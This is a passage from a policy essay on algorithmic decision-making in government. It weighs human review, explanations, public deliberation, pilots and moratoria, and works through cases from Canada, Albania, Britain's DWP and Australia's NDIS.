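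Gradual disempowerment comes closest to a general case for refusal, because it concerns the total effect of automation. For the same reason, it is a poor guide to any one system. Software that calculates pensions adds almost nothing to the danger, and the same may be true of each of the next hundred programs. A legislature that judges each one separately could approve them all, even if it would have rejected the combined result. If it takes the danger seriously, it has to decide in advance which functions people must keep, and refuse even good systems for those functions. Engin and colleagues propose a similar "non-delegable core".

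## Testing whether accommodation gives people back a part in decisions

Even if a legislature reserves some functions for people, algorithms will still shape many other public decisions. Accommodation should let the people affected by those decisions learn the grounds for them, dispute those grounds and sometimes change the result. Danaher examined four ways to achieve this: human review, drugs or implants that improve people's thinking, recording devices that citizens use to monitor officials, and partnerships between people and their own algorithms. An agency could adopt any of these without giving the public more say, so we need to know how each can fail and how to detect the failure.

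### The legal right to human review

Of the four, only human review is common in law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has replaced the 1995 European directive that Danaher cited. Its Article 22 gives people a right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises. The last exception matters most for governments, because a legislature can let its tax agency decide by software alone if the law also provides suitable safeguards.

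*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Another 14 stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

Article 22's restriction on solely automated decisions leaves out most of the systems people have protested about, because a judge or caseworker makes the final decision. It may also tempt agencies to have staff approve the software's decisions without reading them. But Britain's Information Commissioner's Office advises that a decision does not escape Article 22 just because a human has "rubberstamped" it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score from the German company SCHUFA was itself an automated decision if lenders drew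 strongly on it. An agency whose officials nearly always follow a score therefore cannot assume that their approval puts it outside Article 22.

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that they would turn it from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker. An early draft of the member states' position appeared to drop the changes, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed their final position on 21 October 2026, but none of the GDPR amendments is law yet (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*). The European Parliament should settle its position in February (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*), and the two sides must then negotiate. The existing Article 22 applies until they finish.

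Britain has already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which keeps the tight restriction only for decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records. Organisations may automate other significant decisions if they tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and ask for a human to intervene. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no meaningful human involvement, which makes it harder to get around the law with token approval. But for most decisions, people now have to ask for a human afterwards because the law doesn't require one from the start.

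The right to ask for a review puts the burden on the person the decision has harmed. Green argues that many people lack the means or knowledge to ask, and that the damage may be done before they get a review. An agency can check for the first problem by comparing who asks for reviews with who receives bad decisions. If poor claimants suffer most of the errors but seldom ask for a review, the right isn't reaching them.

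### Notice, a hearing and an impartial adjudicator

A right to human review achieves little if the person has nothing to show the reviewer. Danaher discusses a fuller proposal from 2014 by Kate Crawford and Jason Schultz, who call it "procedural data due process". The government would have to tell people when a predictive system had targeted them. They could then examine the evidence and the logic applied to it, and appeal to an impartial adjudicator such as a court.

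Real systems have failed at each of these steps. People whom SyRI flagged received no notice, so they could not object. Idaho kept secret its reasons for cutting disabled adults' budgets, so they would have had little to dispute at a hearing. Robodebt's victims could go to a tribunal, but the department continued the scheme even after losing there. An adjudicator who can correct only the case at hand may not help anyone else, so the proposal also needs a rule that when an agency loses on a point that affects other people, it must either appeal or change its system.

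Article 26(11) of the EU's AI Act will require organisations that use certain high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make a decision about them. The 2026 amendments set fixed start dates for this duty, according to Digital Policy Alert. It should begin in December 2027 for systems that help decide on public benefits. Notice is the easiest of Crawford and Schultz's three elements to provide, and many Europeans will have waited more than three years for it since the Act became law.

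### Whether reviewers catch mistakes

Most laws on human review assume that a person who can overrule a system will overrule it when it is wrong. Green found little evidence that people do this. People often defer to automated advice, a tendency that psychologists call automation bias. They may overlook a problem because the software raised no alert, or follow its advice despite evidence that it is wrong. Police officers in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a match that was clearly wrong.

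Reviewers also overrule systems that are right, as many judges do with risk scores. Green cites evidence that some judges treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A reviewer can therefore add a bias the software did not have.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Adding the AI helped when people were better than it, but adding people made the results worse when the AI was better. Explaining the AI's advice to people made no significant difference. Most of the experiments were not about government, and they date from 2020 to 2023, so the size of these effects may not carry over to a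 benefits office.

Some simple arithmetic explains why a competent reviewer can do harm. Suppose that a share *e* of a system's recommendations are wrong. The reviewer corrects a share *c* of the wrong ones and mistakenly changes a share *w* of the right ones. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*ec* > (1 − *e*)*w*

Take an invented reviewer who corrects 40% of wrong recommendations and spoils 8% of right ones.

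| Recommendations out of 1,000 | System wrong 25% of the time | System wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ones that the reviewer corrects | 100 | 40 |
| Right ones that the reviewer spoils | 60 | 72 |
| Change in total errors | 40 fewer | 32 more |

This reviewer is five times as likely to change a wrong recommendation as a right one, yet makes the better system worse. When a system's error rate is below about 17%, the reviewer introduces more errors than they correct. An agency that improves its software without improving its reviewers may therefore find that review adds errors overall. But the formula counts all errors equally, and an agency might reasonably accept several missed audits to avoid one wrongful removal of a child.

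Review may also fail to prevent discrimination. *The impact of human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes an experiment with 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one that was fair. A person who sees one application at a time may be unable to tell that the system treats women worse on average. Finding such a fault requires comparing thousands of decisions.

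Reviewers do better when they have information the system lacks. Green mentions a study of child protection staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of their screening tool's mistaken scores. The staff had the caller's account and the family's records as well as the score, so they could notice when a score looked wrong. The officials who checked risk scores in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal did not know why a score was high, so they had little to compare it with.

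An agency can test whether its reviewers are effective. A low reversal rate could mean that the software is excellent or that nobody is reading the files. To find out which, the agency could add cases with known mistakes and correct cases to the reviewers' queue, without letting the results affect anyone, and count how many mistakes they catch and how many correct decisions they wrongly change. It should also measure how often new information from the claimant changes the result. If such information rarely does, review may correct some errors but leave claimants as passive as before, and may amount to little more than the clicking of "approve" that Livermore fears.

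Green is more worried about agencies relying on review without testing it, because the promise of review can help a poor system win approval. Supreme courts in Indiana and Wisconsin allowed risk scores in sentencing partly because judges could decide how much weight to give them. Northpointe admitted that its COMPAS scores could be wrong and encouraged staff to override them. If a score then leads to a bad decision, the supplier and the agency can both blame the system's least powerful user for failing to reject it.

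Requiring "meaningful" review does not solve this by itself. None of the policies Green examined defines the word precisely, though they suggest that reviewers must understand how the system works, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Many judges already have that authority, and it has not made their overrides reliable. Understanding the system and considering all the information take time and training, which an agency that bought software to save staff time may not want to pay for.

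### Whether review replaces one elite with another

One of Danaher's two objections of principle to human review is that nobody can properly review a system that no human can follow, and that outlawing such systems might sacrifice some of their benefits.

Danaher's other objection applies even to systems that people can interpret. Few citizens know enough to examine an algorithm, so they would have to rely on experts to explain it. A court hearing an appeal would need experts too, and he doubts that judges or citizens would feel confident enough to challenge those experts. Review would then replace the threat of algocracy with the threat of epistocracy, because a technical elite would control what everyone else understood about public decisions.

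People already depend on experts in this way. A taxpayer relies on an accountant, and few voters could check the engineering behind a flood defence. Danaher acknowledges this dependence but sees it as a compromise that people should escape if they can, not a reason to accept more of it. He also thinks data mining could make the imbalance worse, since governments and large companies control the datasets.

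The force of this objection depends on whom the expert works for. If only the supplier's engineers understand a system, a claimant has to trust the side she is arguing against. She is much better off if she can choose her own expert and get a second opinion. The campaigners against the care algorithms in Missouri and Idaho may not have understood everything their experts did, but those experts answered to them. Although claimants would still have to rely on one elite or another, a right of review would considerably reduce the danger of epistocracy if it included access to the system for outside experts and funding for claimants who cannot afford them.

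### Better minds and more cameras

Danaher's next two measures try to help citizens directly, so that they need not rely on experts. In 2013 he suggested that drugs, brain stimulation or implants might make public decisions more legitimate by helping people process more information and control distorting emotions. He later concluded that this would not be enough. Raising everyone to the level of the cleverest people alive might reduce the power of experts, but even those people cannot follow a process that weighs billions of data points.

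Enhancement might therefore work only if a law also limited governments to systems that the ablest humans could understand. Danaher finds this combination the most promising. Governments cannot plan around it now, because it would need treatments that do not yet exist and a way to give them to everyone. It would also need a large programme of public education, since people with better memories would still have to learn how a tax algorithm works.

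The other measure is sousveillance, in which citizens watch those in authority. Its best-known advocate, the engineer Steve Mann, argues that citizens with wearable cameras could give officials documentary evidence instead of only their word. Danaher replies that a recording does not help if the reasons for a decision lie in software.

This is right about the reasoning, but recordings can still expose false inputs. The assessor who wrote that an amputee had no foot problems gave the home-care software misleading information, and a video of the visit would have helped the patient prove it. Citizens' recordings are useful where officials gather information in person, but not where, for example, a tax agency gets a taxpayer's records from her bank.

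### Personal AI assistants

The last of Danaher's measures was to give each person their own algorithm to help them deal with everyone else's. He also considered merging people with machines, but he thought this was too speculative to rely on and doubted that individual moral agents would survive it. He found a separate assistant more realistic. Millions of people now have something close to the assistant he imagined, so his three objections to it are worth revisiting.

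One objection was that most people could not build such an assistant and would have to rely on others to build it. People can now use assistants without building them, but they depend on the few companies that provide them, so the threat of epistocracy remains. The threat is weaker than Danaher feared in one respect, because someone who distrusts one company's assistant can ask another company's assistant the same question.

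He also argued that data mining favours whoever controls large datasets, and it still does. An assistant can explain only what the agency discloses or the person can supply. If a Robodebt victim had given an assistant her payslips and the department's letter, it could have told her that the department had simply averaged her income and that the payslips proved her fortnightly reports correct. But an assistant could not have told a Dutch family why SyRI had flagged them, because the government kept the warning signs secret.

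Danaher's third objection was that people might stop thinking for themselves. In the chess tournaments of the time, teams of people and computers played better than either alone, but the best human players were not always the best partners, because they second-guessed the machine too often. He argued that if people succeed by deferring to the machine, personal assistants could turn them into recipients of advice sooner than public algorithms would.

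Few trials have studied people using an assistant to challenge a government decision, but medicine offers a comparison. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave about 1,300 people in Britain a description of a medical case and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the full description, the language models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who consulted the same models identified one in fewer than 35%, no better than people who used their usual sources. Users often left out important details and did not always recognise the right answer when a model gave it. Current models are much stronger than the 2024 models in the study, so they may be better at asking for missing details. But a benefits claimant could still leave out a change of address three years ago, because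 she may not know that it matters.

Another experiment addresses Danaher's worry about deference. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave nearly a thousand Turkish school students different kinds of help with mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without one, but they produced correct answers without learning how to reach them, and did 17% worse in a later exam that they took alone. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm.

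Some philosophers would say that this does not matter. According to Andy Clark and David Chalmers's extended mind thesis, a person's mental processes can include the tools she relies on, such as a notebook she uses in place of memory. By the same reasoning, an assistant could perhaps be part of her understanding. Danaher answers that the thesis is too controversial to support a political solution, and that legitimate participation requires conscious understanding. Someone who uses a calculator, for example, gets the right answer without being aware of the steps.

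One can test for this kind of understanding without settling the philosophy. The test is whether the claimant, once she has closed the assistant, can say why the agency refused her and what fact would show that it was wrong. If she can, the assistant has taught her something, as a good lawyer might, and she meets Danaher's moderate standard. If the assistant wrote a successful appeal that she cannot explain, it has represented her and she has her money, but she still does not understand the decision. Most claimants would gladly accept that, and they may be right to. A fluent explanation can also mislead, because an assistant that sees only a refusal letter may offer a plausible reason that played no part in the decision.

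Another danger is that agencies will answer large numbers of AI-written appeals with AI-written replies. Two programs could then settle a case that neither the claimant nor an official had thought about. An agency could guard against this by letting the claimant speak to the person with the power to change the decision.

### Explaining what would have changed the decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in *Counterfactual explanations without opening the black box* (2017) as a way to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. The method runs the system repeatedly on altered versions of a person's record, searching for the one closest to the original that produces the result the person wanted.

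European law has moved towards such explanations. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible account of how an automated system used their data, and that a complex formula is not enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell them how much the result would have changed with different data.

Usually there are many such explanations, and somebody has to decide which is "closest". Suppose a tax agency would not have selected a woman for audit if she had claimed €900 less in travel costs, or if she had filed two weeks earlier. Both explanations are true, but the first makes the audit look much more sensible, and the agency can choose to give only that one. Agencies should therefore give several explanations, or let people try out changes themselves.

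Chomanski objected that people need technical skill to judge such a method, but they can sometimes judge it by its results. If an agency tells an applicant that C$2,000 more in savings would have changed its decision, she can save the money and apply again. Nobody can test a prison sentence or a single audit this way, so the objection has more force in those cases.

Counterfactuals are most useful for contesting a decision when they show that it relied on a factual error. A man who learns that the agency would have paid him if he had not had a second job can reply that he has never had one. Pamuk pointed out that counterfactuals do not help someone who disputes the rule itself. An agency could test whether its explanations help by comparing how often people correct their records or win appeals when they receive explanations and when they don't.

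### Canada's visa triage

Canada has tried harder than most governments to make its systems accountable. Federal agencies must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns each system a level from one to four, and higher levels require stricter safeguards. In *Is This Not Enough?*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) compared what the immigration department disclosed about one system with what visa applicants wanted to know.

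The system sorts visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity and automatically finds some applicants eligible. An officer still checks those applicants for other grounds of refusal, such as security, and only officers refuse applications. The system uses a decision tree, a series of simple questions that a person can follow. Outside reviewers at the National Research Council praised its transparency but suggested that the department also try more complex models. The department kept the decision tree because it was easier to explain.

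On paper, this is a good example of accommodation. The system is interpretable, humans make the adverse decisions, experts outside the department have reviewed it, and the government has published the assessment. The assessment rated the system's overall impact as moderate and its effect on people's rights and freedoms as little or none.

But the assessment leaves out much of what an applicant would want to know. Only nine of its 65 risk questions ask for a long written answer. It gives little detail about which facts the system uses, how it defines complexity or how the sorting affects waiting times. It mentions tests for bias and records of overrides, but repeatedly notes that many of these documents are not public.

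Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts from five Reddit forums about Canadian immigration to learn what applicants thought of the process. About 5% concerned visitor visas directly. In one, someone asked why an officer had refused a friend who wanted to change planes in Canada. The friend had reported C$1,500 for a stopover of about four hours. The refusal letter said that his finances were "insufficient" but not how much would have been enough. Other posters compared waiting times because the official estimates did not tell them when to expect an answer. One pregnant woman wanted her parents with her for the birth and had to guess whether to apply again immediately or wait. An Afghan living in Kuwait asked whether to apply alone or with his family, and how much money to show.

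The posters are not a representative sample, because people with a problem are more likely to post and the researchers could not retrieve deleted messages. Posters also seldom mention the algorithm. An officer, not the software, decided that C$1,500 was too little, so even a complete account of the decision tree would not have told the friend what he wanted to know. The posts are therefore evidence that the disclosure did not answer applicants' questions, but not that the algorithm caused their difficulties.

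The department had answered an auditor's questions, such as whether it could reproduce the model and how often it retrained it. It may have given up some accuracy to keep the model interpretable, but the benefit went to people who could read the technical documents. Its safeguards also worked against each other. Officers do not know the rules the system uses to sort applications, which should keep its assessment from influencing them, but it also means they cannot tell applicants why their applications went into the slow queue.

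The impact rating also did not account for the harm caused by waiting. A refusal may be legally reversible, but a successful second application does not help someone who has already missed a wedding or a birth. Das and colleagues add that the system speeds up routine applications most, so it mainly benefits people who already had the least trouble. Applicants who have to guess at the rules may also shape their documents to fit a rumour, which can lead to more checks and longer delays for later applicants.

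The department could publish waiting times for each group of applications, state in each refusal how much money the officer would have expected, and ask refused applicants whether they understood the reason. These steps would help more than another technical document. If most refused applicants could not say what they would need to change, the disclosure would have failed, however complete it was.

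### Public deliberation

Visa applicants can ask for better explanations, but explanations do not give them a say in the rules. Most measures to accommodate algocracy have this limit because they start after a system has affected someone. Public deliberation could start earlier, while the government is still deciding what the system should do.

*Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) proposes, but does not test, a way for people to deliberate on decisions where large groups disagree and no accepted standard can settle the matter. One example is the choice of a fairness measure for COMPAS. Officials may care most about overall accuracy, while defendants care more about how often it wrongly labels people high-risk. A vote would only add up the opinions people started with. Instead, people with opposing interests would write a policy proposal together, using tools that explain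 the trade-offs to non-specialists. They would not have to agree in the end, and Shen and colleagues would measure their views before and after.

Citizens' juries suggest that ordinary people can manage such a task. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes two British juries, each of 18 people, that spent five days considering when AI decisions should have to be explained. Most jurors preferred accuracy to explanations in medical cases, such as diagnosing a stroke. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They made the trade-off that Danaher's mixed account of legitimacy requires without needing to understand any particular algorithm. But the juries were research exercises, and no agency had to follow their conclusions.

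Green's alternative to human oversight would give the public more power. An agency would have to write a justification for using an algorithm, including evidence that any human review it planned would work. It would publish the justification and could not use the system until the public had reviewed and approved it. This would force the agency to test its reviewers before relying on them. The process could also become a formality, like human review itself. Signs of that would be agencies signing contracts before the public had seen the justification, or a long series of approvals with no rejections or changes.

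Organisers also have to decide who counts as the public. A jury of Canadian residents could debate how to sort visa applications, but the applicants live abroad and cannot vote in Canada. Unless the organisers invited some applicants, the people with the most at stake would again have no part in the decision.

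## Choosing between the two: conditions, intermediate options and worked cases

Most systems have both strengths and faults. One may catch more tax evasion than auditors do but leave taxpayers without reasons for its decisions, while another may come with clear explanations but perform no better than the staff it replaced. Anyone deciding on such a system needs to know which faults matter most and whether something short of a ban would fix them.

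### Six questions to ask in order

The questions below combine points from Danaher, Chomanski, Green and others. The order of the questions is a suggestion, and no court or legislature has adopted it. Someone who cares more about procedure than results might put the question about reasons before the one about gains.

| Question | Answer that favours accommodation | Answer that favours resistance |
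|---|---|---|
| 1. Is the gain shown in use, against the real human alternative? | A trial found better results than staff achieve without the system | The agency has only a forecast, a simulation or a comparison with chance |
| 2. Can people find and reverse errors before they do serious harm? | The decision takes effect slowly, or the agency can restore what a person lost | Money, care or liberty goes first and the review comes later |
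| 3. Can affected people get reasons they can act on? | They learn which facts counted and can correct or dispute them | They learn only that a system selected them |
| 4. Did a legislature authorise the criteria? | It debated what the system may consider, and why | Officials or a supplier chose the criteria under a general power |
| 5. Do the burdens fall on those least able to contest them? | They fall widely, or on people with money and advisers | They fall on people who are poor, ill or foreign and seldom appeal |
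| 6. Could the authority still stop? | It has kept trained staff, its data and the right to leave the contract | Only the supplier can do the work |

Gains come first because a government that gains nothing from a system has no reason to accept its opacity. The gain has to appear in actual use, since the improvement that researchers predicted for bail in New York did not appear when judges elsewhere received scores. The system also has to improve on what the agency would otherwise do, so beating random selection proves little if experienced staff would do so too.

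An average gain does not help someone who loses her care before anyone corrects the mistake. Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud falsely accused more than 20,000 people, some of whom faced fines of up to $100,000. It helps to compare how long a correction takes with how long a person can manage before the damage becomes serious. A man who needs an aide to get out of bed cannot wait even three days for a correction, whereas a taxpayer can usually wait three months for the agency to cancel a mistaken audit.

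Reasons for a decision matter partly because they expose errors. Often only the claimant knows that a record is wrong, and she can't point this out unless she knows that the record counted against her.

Legislative authority comes later in the order because a legislature can grant it at any time but cannot make a system accurate by voting for it. Stone and Mittelstadt would probably move it up, since they think power without proper authorisation is illegitimate however good its results.

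The question about burdens affects how much evidence to demand for the other answers. When the people affected are too ill to appeal or can't understand the letter, many mistakes can go unchallenged. A low number of appeals is then poor evidence that an agency's decisions are sound, though agencies often cite it as such.

Whether the authority can stop using the system comes last because it concerns the future. If it cannot stop, however, the problem is urgent, because it could not act on anything else it learned. In Britain, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) warned that the public sector depends on a few large technology companies, such as Palantir, Microsoft and AWS, and that the government seems "worryingly comfortable" with this.

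### When the answers conflict

If nobody knows whether a system improves results, a small trial may be reasonable, but full use is not, because the government has to justify using an opaque system.

Serious harm that nobody can undo should normally rule out a use, however large the gain, unless the agency can show that the system causes less of this harm than staff would cause without it. The rule is strict because the person who suffers the harm is seldom the one who benefits. The exception is needed because officials cause irreversible harm too. In the American child protection trial, fewer children went to hospital with injuries when staff could see a risk score, so a rule against every dangerous tool would have left more children hurt.

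A lack of reasons or authority usually justifies suspending a system rather than abolishing it, because the agency can still publish its criteria and the legislature can still debate them. The case for abolition is stronger if they have had time to do this and have not. If nobody can explain the system at all, the decision depends on how large the gain is and how much is at stake for the people affected.

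Sometimes an authority can no longer safely stop a bad system because people depend on the payments or services it allocates. The authority can then suspend the system's harmful decisions while it rebuilds the alternative, much as a court made Idaho suspend its budget cuts.

### Options between a ban and full use

A moratorium forbids a particular use of a system for a fixed period while lawmakers gather evidence or write rules. The public goes without whatever the system would have achieved in that time. If the system is already running, the agency also needs staff who can take over the day the moratorium begins. A moratorium can easily end without anyone having learned more, so the law that creates it should specify what evidence would justify lifting it and which body must collect it.

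A pilot with an expiry date allows a system to handle a limited number of cases, and the permission lapses unless the legislature renews it. If the system's owner can't win that vote, the system stops without critics having to win a campaign against it. The National Audit Office's *DWP's approach to innovation* found that Britain's benefits department, the DWP, already pilots and refines innovations before using them widely, though it could apply good practice more consistently.

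The people in a pilot bear the risk of its mistakes, and a small pilot can miss rare but serious harms. If a system seriously harms one person in 10,000, a pilot with 5,000 people has about a 61% chance of containing no such case. A pilot would need about 30,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

An agency can also let software grant requests but never refuse them. The DWP does something close to this with advances, which help new claimants of universal credit until their first payment arrives. A machine-learning model estimates how likely each request is to be fraudulent. Some requests go through automatically, but only a member of staff can refuse one. The department's transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, explains that the staff who check risky requests do not see the score or know that the model made the referral. Their queue also includes randomly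 chosen requests, so they cannot assume that every request in it is suspect.

This arrangement costs the government money when the software wrongly approves a request, and it makes some honest people wait. For requests that the model flagged and staff then approved, the median delay was one day longer than for automatic approvals. Where timing matters, as with Canada's visitor visas, a longer wait can amount to a refusal. The arrangement is impossible where people compete for the same thing, because software that awards a contract to one company also refuses it to the others.

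The main drawback of a ban by category, such as the European Union's ban on social scoring, is that it also blocks products that would have done good. This drawback is smallest where legislators object to the use itself, and larger where they object only to the poor quality of current products, because the products may improve while the statute stays the same.

The last option is to keep a human alternative running beside the software. Suppose an agency decides 100,000 claims a year and has staff decide a random 5% of them without the system. If each official can handle 1,000 claims a year, this takes five officials. For the price of five salaries, the agency gets an up-to-date comparison between the software and people, and a team that can train others if a court stops the system. The claimants in the 5% may get slower or worse decisions. Letting people choose the human route would avoid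 imposing it on anyone, but it would bias the comparison, because those with good advisers would choose whichever route suited them.

### Albania's AI procurement

In September 2025 Albania's government gave the rank of minister to Diella, a chatbot. The state's information technology agency had built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reported in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. The government announced that, to eliminate corruption and bias, AI would choose the winners of all its supplier contracts, which are worth more than a billion dollars a year.

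In the autumn of 2026, ministers were still describing the use of AI in procurement as a plan. The economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, promised that it would start that autumn, according to a 7 October Abc News headline, *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj*. An undated government notice, MIA's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, gives her target as autumn of the following year. The prime minister, Edi Rama, has since announced that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella in a new procurement system, according to 24 ore's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*. Diella's role has included a video message promoting the government's plan to centralise purchasing, according to 24 ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

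The agency that developed Diella is under investigation for allegedly rigging tenders, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). Sula's *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption* (2026) calls Diella a smokescreen for embezzlement. These allegations are unproven, and they concern people's conduct, not the software's decisions.

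Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Andrew Sorota used Albania as a warning in the New York Times. They fear that citizens whose institutions have failed them will welcome algocracy too quickly, without insisting on transparency or a way to challenge decisions, and will have no recourse when they later feel wronged. Livermore, in The Regulatory Review, is more sympathetic to Albania's use of algocracy than to most others. He thinks it may be defensible because the country has a recognised problem with corruption, and matching bids to requirements on cost, quality and capacity looks like a technical task. But he worries that a governing coalition could lock in criteria that suit it, and that local officials would then lose a means of responding to their communities and forming alliances against the coalition.

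The human alternative is poor, so even mediocre software could improve on it. But nobody can show a gain until the system has awarded contracts and someone has checked the results. Corruption might also move rather than disappear. An official who can no longer choose the winner may still write the requirements so that only one company meets them, and whoever sets the weights for price and quality has power over every tender at once.

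Several other answers favour accommodation. The bidders are companies, and many can afford lawyers. The government could give each bidder its score on every criterion and wait a few weeks before signing, so that losers have time to object. It could also still easily stop using the system. Authorisation is more doubtful, because a prime minister's announcement does not replace a parliamentary debate on the criteria.

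On balance, Albania should run a pilot with an expiry date, in which the software scores bids and flags suspicious ones, a named official signs each award, and a body independent of the developer controls the criteria. A reasonable Albanian could want to go faster, because every month of delay leaves contracts with officials she believes to be corrupt. Another could reject even a pilot until the investigation ends. They disagree mainly about whether it is easier to watch a few people who control the software or many who award contracts by hand.

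### Britain's test on universal credit claims

The DWP regularly checks whether people are receiving the right amount of universal credit. It selects claims that seem at risk of being overpaid or underpaid, as the Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. On 19 November 2026, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported that the department was testing a model to help select these claims. The department said staff would make all the decisions, while researchers warned that the model might disadvantage some claimants.

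Four weeks earlier, the department had told the UK Parliament that it did not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". It was answering an MP who had asked how many claims AI had referred, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed between groups. The department gave none of these figures. Its statement is compatible with the test, because a review is not necessarily a fraud investigation, but a claimant who has to send in months of bank statements may see little difference between the two.

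The best available evidence about how the department might run the new model comes from its older one for advances. DWP's fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), reported that the older model was about three times as effective as random selection at identifying fraud risk. The department counts a referral as correct if staff then refuse the advance. Staff don't know which requests the model chose, so its score cannot sway them, and this makes the result much better evidence than Robodebt's count of its own debts. For case reviews, the department should compare the new model with its present way of choosing claims, which is the real alternative, rather than with random selection. It should also count the underpayments the model finds as well as the overpayments.

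A more accurate model could spare honest claimants a review. Suppose, with invented figures, that the department carries out 5,000 reviews and finds errors in 20% of them, so 4,000 people with correct claims are reviewed. If a model doubled the success rate to 40%, that number would fall to 3,000 for the same number of reviews. But the department has committed to saving £14.6 billion from fraud, error and debt by the end of 2030–31, and is expanding reviews to help meet that target. If it responded to the better model by carrying out more than about 6,700 reviews, more people with correct claims would be reviewed than before.

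A review can do harm even if the claimant's payments never change. In *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman* (2026), a disabled woman told Disability News Service that the department had repeatedly reviewed her claim although it knew she had a history of suicidal thoughts. Her case shows why a median delay of one day would be a poor measure of the harm from reviews, though it is not evidence about the new model.

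The advances model also raises doubts about fairness. It flagged foreign nationals more often than British ones, though staff refused about the same share of flagged requests in each group. As a result, a foreign national with an honest request was more likely to face a check. Some age groups fared worse, because the model flagged them more often than people aged 35 to 44 and was right about them less often. The department promised to retrain the model. IMA (2026), a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, was satisfied from confidential information that nationality was not a factor in the model. That is somewhat reassuring, but other facts can act as proxies for nationality, and claimants cannot check the confidential information themselves.

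The department could not test for race or sex because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. Amnesty International therefore argued that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination", according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* adds that the department went to court to try to keep details of the model's data risks secret. The model's name is also missing from the public record. The department has a fair reason to hide some details from fraudsters, but this hardly explains why it could not give Parliament overall success rates.

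Stopping would be easy now, since the department has tested the model only on a limited scale and still has its existing method. A pilot is therefore reasonable if it has an end date, a comparison with existing selection, published results and a limit on repeated reviews of vulnerable people. The department should also tell claimants after a review whether the model selected them and which facts counted towards the decision. Telling them earlier would mean telling the staff too, which would undo the benefit of keeping staff unaware.

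Someone could reasonably conclude instead that the department must not use the model on anyone until it can test for racial bias. A pilot might supply the missing data, but it would expose claimants to the possible discrimination. Counsel, a magazine for barristers, suggests that claimants could also go to court to challenge such profiling as discriminatory or irrational, or to argue that a decision was solely automated, though the department would probably dispute that.

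### Australia's disability budgets

Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for the support that disabled people need to wash, work or leave the house. The government plans to use an algorithm to determine how much each person gets. In September 2026 the algorithm had still not been validated, or approved by the regulator of medical devices, according to Weisenberger (2026), in *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*

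The plan comes at a time of large cuts. On 19 August 2026, Parliament passed a law changing the scheme, after a budget that forecast savings of A$37.8 billion over four years, as SBS News' *NDIS reforms set to become law* (2026) reported. Some people's budgets started to shrink in October, according to the NDIS's *Changes to support budgets from 1 October* (2026). If an algorithm later produces low budgets, it may be hard to tell whether the formula underestimated people's needs or correctly applied a political decision to spend less. The government should publish how much of any reduction comes from each.

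The most important fact about the plan is what people may change after the software produces a figure. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that staff would have no discretion to alter a computer-generated plan, and that a tribunal could order a new assessment but not change the plan or its funding. That report predates the new law, so anyone judging the system should check the final rules.

A new assessment helps if the assessor recorded a fact wrongly, but if the formula leaves out something important, the result will be much the same. Suppose a woman's budget assumes that her husband can lift her, but he has a bad back. A second assessment can correct the budget if the questionnaire has a place to record his bad back. Otherwise, only somebody with the power to depart from the formula can correct it.

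The new law also limits early reassessment, another way of correcting a plan. According to the NDIS (2026), people can ask for one only if their needs or their living, education, work or informal support arrangements have changed in a significant and lasting way. The agency then has 90 days to decide whether to reassess the plan. Someone whose budget was wrong from the beginning, but whose circumstances have not changed, would not seem to qualify. People can still request variations for short-term or urgent changes.

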